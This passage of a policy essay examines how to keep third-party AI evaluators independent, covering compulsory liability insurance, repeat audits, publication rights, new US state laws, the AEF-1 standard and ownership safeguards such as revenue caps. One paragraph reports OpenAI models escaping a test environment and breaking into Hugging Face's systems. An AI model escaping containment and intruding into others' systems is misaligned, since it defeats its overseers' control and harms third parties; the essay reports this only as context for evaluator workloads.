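In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the Institute for Law & AI objects that IVOs would usually depend on income from the developers they certify. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for its mistake.

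Suppose a model has a 2% chance each year of causing $500m of damage that the developer would have to pay for. An insurer needs to charge $10m a year to cover this, ignoring its other costs. If it wins the developer's business by estimating the chance at 0.5%, it will charge $2.5m and lose an average of $7.5m a year. An evaluator that made the same mistake would keep its fee. Developers could still shop around for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the losses from underestimating the risk, even if it believed its own estimate.

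A lenient insurer may not be penalized for a long time. If the annual risk of a claim is 2%, there is an 82% chance of no claim in ten years. Until a claim occurs, the insurer looks more successful than its careful competitors, and the manager who set the price may collect ten years of bonuses and leave before then.

Insurers may also pay for safety work that no developer would fund alone. A separate essay from the Institute for Law & AI compares them to a company that insures a whole neighbourhood and so gains more than any one homeowner from protecting it. An insurer that covered several developers would similarly benefit from better tests of all their models.

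The argument fails for the largest catastrophes. Suppose the policy covers $1bn and the model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100bn of damage. The developer could halve this chance by spending $50m a year. That would prevent an expected $500m of damage a year but save the insurer only $5m, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it. The developer also has little reason to do it if a much smaller loss would bankrupt it.

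The nuclear industry had the same problem. According to Aashish Reddy's blog, the US Price-Anderson Act made reactor operators buy as much private insurance as they could get, and insurers formed a syndicate to share the risk. Pooling lets insurers cover larger losses, but a large enough accident would still exceed what they could pay.

*Reinsuring AI* (2025) would therefore supplement compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring smaller losses and government-backed reinsurance for extreme ones. This would help compensate victims, but taxpayers would then bear the largest risks, and the government would need its own evaluators to know what to charge. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. The price of such a bond would show how investors with money at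 stake judge the risk. But a bond can't pay out more than its investors put in, and no financial contract is much use after a disaster that destroys the financial system.

Insurance also depends on the courts, because an insurer only cares about damage that the developer would have to pay for. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, therefore warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. A law that protected certified developers from lawsuits would weaken the insurer's reason to be strict.

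Insurers aren't ready to replace evaluators either. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers pulling back from AI risks. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, insurers lack good models of the risks from the most advanced systems, and without these they can't reward the right precautions. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that they have no trusted third party to tell them how likely a catastrophe is. Insurers would need to hire evaluators, though they would have good reason to want strict ones. Compulsory insurance is therefore a promising way to change who chooses the evaluator, but only for losses that insurers can afford.

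### Repeating tests and reading the files

Even an evaluator the developer didn't choose may cut corners or hope for a job with that developer. Kalkar and colleagues would reserve part of their fund for repeat evaluations, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto.

In the earlier example, softening a report saved the evaluator an expected $4m, at a 10% risk of losing $20m through exposure. Suppose a second team repeats a random quarter of all evaluations and catches half of the softened reports among those it repeats. The chance of exposure rises to about 21%, so the expected cost rises from $2m to about $4.25m, and softening no longer pays. This only works if exposure costs the evaluator business, so the results of the repeat evaluations need to affect who gets the next assignment.

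Repeating a quarter of evaluations would add roughly a quarter to the cost of testing. The developer would also have to keep the same version of the model available and grant the same access twice. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so the second result may arrive after customers have switched to a newer model, too late to warn them. It could still deter the evaluator from softening its next report.

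Repeat tests are less useful for detecting softened wording, but an inspector with access to the evaluator's logs, drafts and emails could see, for example, that it changed a risk rating from "high" to "moderate" after a call with the developer. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the oversight body would inspect some cases chosen at random, some that were especially important and some that drew credible complaints. If an evaluator hadn't supported its conclusions, it would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop it from getting new work.

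Evaluators might respond by putting less in writing. To prevent this, they could be required to leave a sealed first draft, like the one suggested earlier for research, with the oversight body. This would cost almost nothing. Inspectors would then have to ask why the conclusions changed after the first draft, not just whether the file contains enough evidence.

### What evaluators should be free to publish

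Private checks don't help a reader who has only the published report. At a minimum, an evaluator should have the right to publish its overall conclusion by a fixed date, even if the developer dislikes it. It should also be able to say what access the developer refused, what kind of evidence the developer removed, and whether the missing evidence makes the conclusion look stronger or weaker than it is. METR had this kind of right at Anthropic and used it to disclose the heavy redactions in its November review.

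Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and give the public a standard statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limitations. They would also let an evaluator conclude that it had too little evidence to judge. Otherwise, a developer could get a clean result by limiting the evaluator's access.

Nobody has tested these rights in an experiment, but Sangiorgi and Spatt's model of hidden ratings gives a reason to go beyond them. A public register could list every evaluation when it begins, so that readers could see if a vetoed report was missing. Developers might reasonably object that this would reveal unreleased models, but each entry could be kept private until the model's release or for six months, whichever came first.

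Developers may also respond to stronger publication rights by giving evaluators less access. As long as evaluations are voluntary, an evaluator may have to accept some limits on what it can publish in order to see anything important. A law that required both access and publication would mean evaluators didn't have to choose between them.

### What the new laws require

Lawmakers have so far left the choice of evaluator mostly to the companies:

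| Law | Must companies have an evaluation? | Who chooses and pays? | Main test for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The company may do both | The state designates it; the company can't control it |
| California AB 1405 | No, but audits for compliance with state law need a registered auditor | The company may do both | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
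| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers | The developer | Neither has a financial interest in the other |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Typically the company | The state approves up to five evaluators for a pilot |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Yes, twice a year, for the largest developers | Typically the developer | The US Department of Commerce licenses it |

One of the two California laws, AB 1405, allows only "reasonable compensation", while the other and the Illinois law ban or restrict fees that depend on the result. These rules do little about the usual temptation, which is the hope of being hired again.

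California's governor signed SB 813 in September 2026. An early version would have given certified developers immunity from civil lawsuits over harm caused by their AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. The state has until 2028 to set the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO). Each IVO will then report every year on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. It must describe anything it redacts from these reports, but the law doesn't require it to publish its evaluations.

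AB 1405 has stricter rules about the people who do audits. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor can't look for a job with the company during the audit, or audit a system the auditor helped build. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for ten years, and can't stop their own employees from reporting violations to the state's attorney general. Each report must describe gaps in the auditor's access, but it goes to the company, which doesn't have to show it to anyone else. Lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal to stop auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit.

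Illinois is the only one of these states to make evaluations compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies to developers with annual revenue above $500m that train very large models. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, and the lead auditor must sign the report. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own published safety framework. The developer writes that framework, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass the audit.

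The Illinois developer also publishes the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security or public safety if it describes and justifies what it removed. The copy it must send to state officials is redacted too. The audit provisions don't give the auditor a right to publish anything or to say how a redaction affects its conclusions. METR's contract with Anthropic protected readers better in this respect.

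Connecticut's pilot leaves more room to experiment. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five evaluators, and a research institute will assess the programme and make recommendations, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Verified companies can use the result to support their case in court. Participation is voluntary, so companies that expect a bad result can stay out, and even a successful pilot may provide little evidence about how evaluators treat reluctant clients.

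The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire federally licensed IVOs to check whether the developers are controlling catastrophic risks. The IVOs would report to federal officials, which would make it harder for a developer to hide a finding. But the discussion draft that preceded the bill would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would put *L* in the earlier inequality, the amount a decision-maker would have to pay personally, close to zero for every ownership form.

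The California and Illinois laws don't favour any ownership form. SB 813 defines an AI auditor as a "person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation". AB 1405 involves ownership only indirectly, because licensed accounting firms can follow their profession's standards instead of the law's independence rules, and other state laws require accountants to own at least half of such firms.

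The laws restrict some financial ties, though not equally well. Illinois's law would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic, because Anthropic owns shares in Goodfire. It might not stop Accenture, whose main tie to Anthropic is the money it earns helping clients use Claude, because the law doesn't define "financial interest". California's AB 1405 is more likely to apply to this tie, since it also covers business relationships. Neither law mentions an investor that owns shares in both the evaluator and the developer, the conflict that Berkshire Hathaway's stake created at Moody's. Illinois's wording seems to leave out this conflict, because neither company would own any of the other.

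Illinois could fix the larger problem with a small amendment. Developers would still pay for their yearly audits, but the state would pick each auditor from a list of qualified ones. The first audits aren't due until 2028, which leaves time to draw up the list.

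## Rules for the evaluator's own ownership and governance

Even when a developer neither chooses nor pays an evaluator, the evaluator's owners, donors or staff could still lose from an honest report. Berkshire Hathaway's stake in Moody's created this problem, and assigning rating agencies at random wouldn't have removed it. AI evaluators have begun to write rules about their own finances and governance, but these rules are voluntary.

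### The evaluators' own standard

On 4 December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations, with a checklist. Evaluators wrote these rules, which readers are supposed to judge them by. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says METR staff contributed to the standard.

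AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. According to Adan and colleagues, it covers whether the evaluator had enough access, computing power and time, controlled its own methods and conclusions, and explained them openly. Its rule on ownership is that the "system provider" (the developer under evaluation) must not have had "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose relevant conflicts, including any shares that the developer's competitors hold in it.

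The AEF-1 standard allows evaluators to charge fees. SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause a biological disaster, helped write the standard and follows it. It asks some companies to cover its costs, takes no money for other jobs, and never accepts funding that depends on the results.

The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Over 100 people signed it that September, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have "other significant commercial business" with it, or reward it for particular findings. The signatories also want funding arrangements that would continue after an unflattering report.

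Accenture would have trouble meeting the condition on other business, because it also helps its clients adopt Claude. It is less clear whether Goodfire would meet the condition on ownership. Anthropic has bought shares in Goodfire, but the letter doesn't specify how large a stake would count as owning an evaluator.

In their January 2026 paper for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, including shareholdings, and for cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Some evaluators' own rules are stricter. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants and investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate, but allows payment for the work itself.

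| Rules | Developers' shares in the evaluator | Shares in developers held by the evaluator or its staff |
|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The developer under evaluation can't have control; the evaluator discloses competitors' stakes | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | No frontier AI company can own or govern the evaluator | The evaluator discloses and reduces conflicts |
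| Brundage and colleagues | The auditor discloses financial relationships | The auditor discloses financial relationships |
| Apollo Research | No investment from organisations it evaluates | Staff with a financial interest don't work on the evaluation |
| Transluce | Not applicable, because it is a nonprofit | It holds none; staff with a significant interest don't work on the evaluation |

### Bak-Coleman's objections

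Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. One is in the checklist question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". An evaluator can truthfully answer no even if a staff member left the developer last month or has an offer to join it next month. METR answered no in its November assessment of Anthropic's research, although one member of its team had been discussing a job at Anthropic.

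The wording supports this objection, but METR did disclose the job talks elsewhere in the same report. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seems to require this, so the gap is in the checklist more than in the standard. But the general duty didn't always make up for that gap. Bak-Coleman also found that a former OpenAI employee had worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't mention the person's previous job.

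The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. AEF-1 could adopt this rule by adding one sentence. A four-year ban on evaluating a former employer would be much more disruptive, because many of the people who can test the most advanced models learned to do so at a developer.

Bak-Coleman's objection about competitors is also correct. AEF-1 bars control only by the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic's models. The evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's stake but could still run the evaluation. SecureBio's own rules already prevent this by barring any AI developer from controlling its assessments.

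American cardiologists use a compromise that might suit Goodfire. If a member of a medical guideline panel has ties to a company, they can discuss products made by its competitors but can't vote on recommendations involving those products. Goodfire could examine OpenAI's models while an evaluator that Anthropic hasn't invested in decided how serious the findings were.

Bak-Coleman also objects that donors to evaluators can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's policy, which it designed to meet AEF-1's requirement, covers where donors work but not what shares they own, which suggests he is right. An evaluator could ask anyone who provides more than 5% of its income whether they own shares in AI companies, and publish their answer or their refusal to give one.

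Disclosure would not remove an evaluator's fear of losing access to the next model, a concern Bak-Coleman also raises. Adan and colleagues make the related point that AEF-1 covers the conditions of a single evaluation, but an evaluator is only independent if it can criticise one model without endangering its access to later ones. That protection would take a law or a long-term contract, because the evaluator can't provide it by changing its own governance.

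The Forum doesn't appear to have replied in the two days since Bak-Coleman published these objections. Its September letter had acknowledged that "far more work will be necessary". The Forum could also argue that AEF-1 only sets minimum conditions, and that the general duty covers whatever the checklist leaves out. But that duty relies on evaluators to recognise their own conflicts, and Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that people underestimate their own bias.

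### A safeguard for each form

The rules above apply to every evaluator, but each ownership form also has its own weak points. The last column of the table shows what kind of evidence supports each safeguard.

| Form | Weak point | Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture-backed firm | Owners hope to sell to a developer | An outside veto over such sales | Reasoning alone |
| Venture-backed firm | Investors also own shares in developers | Disclosure and limits on these stakes | Measured harm at Moody's, but an untested remedy |
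| Nonprofit | It can't afford to lose a large donor | A cap on each funder, and longer grants or an endowment | Analogy with company-funded drug studies |
| Partnership | The partner who signs has little to lose | Personal sign-off with a financial penalty | Measured effects of liability on Chinese auditors |
| Partnership | A partner depends on one client | A cap on each client's share of revenue and of the partner's pay | Analogy with Arthur Andersen |
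| Worker cooperative | Members vote to protect their jobs | Outside directors and a reserve | Reasoning alone |
| Government institute | Ministers have other goals | A legal duty to publish and a protected head | Analogy with bank examiners |

A venture-backed evaluator could give an independent trust a single special share. The share would pay no dividends, but the company couldn't sell stock to an AI developer without the trust's consent. This veto should also cover non-voting shares, because Meta bought 49% of Scale AI without getting any votes. Investors would lose some of the most likely buyers, so they would value the evaluator less and it would raise less money. Even with the veto, a developer could still hire the evaluator's staff.

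The veto wouldn't stop investors from selling to someone else before a softened report comes to light. In the earlier example, exposure would cost the evaluator $20m, and half of the 10% risk of exposure fell after the sale. The investors would bear the whole risk again if they had to leave $20m of the sale price in a locked account for several years, to be paid to the buyer if an earlier report turned out to be softened.

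Disclosure may do little to stop an evaluator from favouring developers that its investors also own shares in. Berkshire's holdings in Moody's and other companies were public, and Moody's still seems to have favoured the companies Berkshire had invested in. A stricter rule might bar anyone who owns more than 5% of an evaluator from owning more than 1% of a developer, but this would exclude some of the investors who know most about AI.

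These questions may soon matter for Apollo. When Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it said it had new governance mechanisms to protect its mission. It also said it was setting up a team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If a developer became a major customer for this software, Apollo would have the kind of other business that the Forum's letter rules out.

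For nonprofits, *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no one funder be the "linchpin" of an evaluator and that AI companies have no seats on its board. A cap on any one funder's share of revenue should count connected donors together. For example, Transluce got 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees. Counted together, they would exceed a 15% cap even if no single employee gave more than 1%.

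An endowment would give a nonprofit more freedom, but few could raise one. An evaluator with a $10m annual budget would need $250m if it spent 4% of its endowment each year. The $71m that METR has raised in commitments would support only about $2.8m a year. Longer grants are more realistic. Five funders could each promise $2m a year for five years, with one grant ending each year. If the funders couldn't withdraw early, an unwelcome report could endanger only a fifth of the next year's income.

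Signing a report puts a partner's reputation at stake, but the Chinese studies measured the effect of putting partners' money at stake. As long as courts can't easily judge an AI evaluation, a partnership agreement could put that money at stake instead, by making partners repay past profits if an inspector finds that they softened a report. In the earlier example, a partner without liability stood to gain $200,000 from softening a report and had a 10% chance of exposure, so the repayment would have to exceed $2m to outweigh the gain.

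A partnership needs to limit how much of a partner's pay comes from one client, as well as each client's share of the firm's revenue. The revenue limit alone wouldn't have helped at Arthur Andersen, where one partner depended on Enron but the firm didn't.

Outside directors wouldn't protect a cooperative's reports if the members could outvote them. The members could keep control of the business but let the outside directors settle disputes over findings. A reserve would make those disputes less bitter. In the earlier example of 50 people who would each lose $30,000 if a client left for a year, a reserve of $1.5m would cover the loss. It would work best if members could never withdraw the money for themselves, because they would then lose little when the cooperative spent it. But members who expect to leave soon would have little reason to save money they can't take with them.

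A government institute's duty to publish should include naming the models it tested, since the UK institute's 2024 results identified them only by colour. The law should also determine which models the institute tests. Otherwise a minister could have it test only foreign models, and it could publish everything it found without ever examining domestic ones. A fixed term for the head and a budget set for several years would make it harder to punish the institute for an unwelcome report, though the fixed term would also make it harder to replace a head who is bad at the job.

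### What a 15% cap would require

Suppose that an evaluator has an income of $10m a year, $4m of it from one developer. A new rule says that no client can provide more than 15% of an evaluator's income. The evaluator has three ways to comply:

| Response | From this developer | From everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | $4m | $6m | $10m |
| Turn work away and find no new income | $1.06m | $6m | $7.06m |
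| Replace the lost fees | $1.5m | $8.5m | $10m |
| Keep the whole contract | $4m | $22.7m | $26.7m |

If the evaluator can't find other income, it shrinks by 29%. To keep the whole contract, it has to earn almost four times as much from everyone else.

The benefit could be large. Suppose a harsh report raises the chance of losing the developer's business for a year by 40 percentage points, and softening it has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator a year's income from everyone else. Before the cap, softening the report saves an expected $1.6m and costs an expected $600,000, so it is profitable. If the evaluator replaces the fees lost to the cap, the expected saving falls to $600,000 and the expected cost rises to $850,000, so softening loses money.

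With these numbers, any cap below 20% would be enough. If the chance of exposure were only 5%, the cap would have to be about 11%. Nobody has measured these chances for AI evaluators, so 15% is a guess. The calculation also assumes that everyone else would mind a softened report, but other developers might not.

An evaluator under a 15% cap needs at least seven sources of income. Transluce's policy gives seven examples of leading developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. An evaluator that worked only for these developers would need all seven as clients and would have to earn almost the same amount from each. The cap would therefore push evaluators to find income from foundations, governments, insurers or businesses that use AI, which are also more likely to want strict reports.

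The cap would favour large companies over specialists. Accenture could accept a contract worth $200m a year, but a specialist would need an income of over $1.3bn to do so. To offset this advantage, the cap should come with the Forum's condition against other business. The cap should also apply separately to each division of a large company, such as Accenture's Faculty.

New evaluators would need time to comply, because a first client provides all of their revenue. The cap could start at 50% and fall to 15% over several years. It would also have to exempt pooled funds, because an evaluator that got most of its work from one would otherwise break the rule. Someone would have to check evaluators' accounts. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would both accredit and fund evaluators, and that body could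 make the cap a condition of accreditation.

### One form or several

It would be simpler to decide which ownership forms are most trustworthy and exclude the others. A regulator could, for instance, count only nonprofits and government institutes as independent. Regulators already have to judge independence. According to GovAI, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to use "adequately qualified independent external evaluators". The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what qualifications and independence these evaluators should have.

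That rule would exclude Apollo and Goodfire, two of the four evaluators working inside OpenAI. Apollo's researchers could have done the same work before it left its nonprofit sponsor, and they kept their skills when it changed form. Under the rule, some might move to a nonprofit, but others might join a developer.

Evaluators are already short-staffed. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that the incident was so large that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

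In Amaravadi and colleagues' study of nursing facilities, the new payment rule affected other facilities about four-fifths as much as for-profit ones, which gives a rough idea of what excluding for-profit evaluators might achieve. If for-profit AI evaluators soften 25% of serious findings, nonprofits would soften 20% at the same ratio. A for-profit specialist that finds 80% of serious problems would then report 60% of the total without softening. A nonprofit would have to find 75% to do as well, so excluding the specialist would help readers only if its replacement were almost as skilled.

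The gap in honesty could be much larger in AI evaluation than in nursing. If for-profits softened half of their serious findings and nonprofits still softened 20%, a nonprofit would need to find only 50% of the problems to match the specialist. A regulator with evidence of such a gap would have a good case for excluding for-profits, but nobody has found that evidence yet.

Allowing several ownership forms also makes agreement between evaluators more informative, because evaluators whose owners have different reasons to soften a report are less likely to soften the same finding. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several evaluators and let them explain where their conclusions differ. Brundage and colleagues also want both for-profit and nonprofit auditors, and suggest that auditors form consortia when none has all the necessary expertise.

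The argument for using two evaluators with different ownership forms rests on reasoning alone, and the studies of joint financial audits, which found no improvement in quality, are a reason for caution. It also fails if the same developer chooses and pays both evaluators, because both then have the same reason to be lenient. A regulator could require such a pair, with no major funder in common, but only for the most capable models, because each evaluation would need twice as many experts, who are scarce.

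Separate rules for each ownership form could also encourage evaluators to choose the form with the lightest rules. If only partnerships had to limit their dependence on any one client, for example, a partnership could become a company and keep its largest client. The limit on client dependence, the ban on pay that depends on results and the requirement to disclose stakes should therefore apply to every private evaluator, whatever its form.
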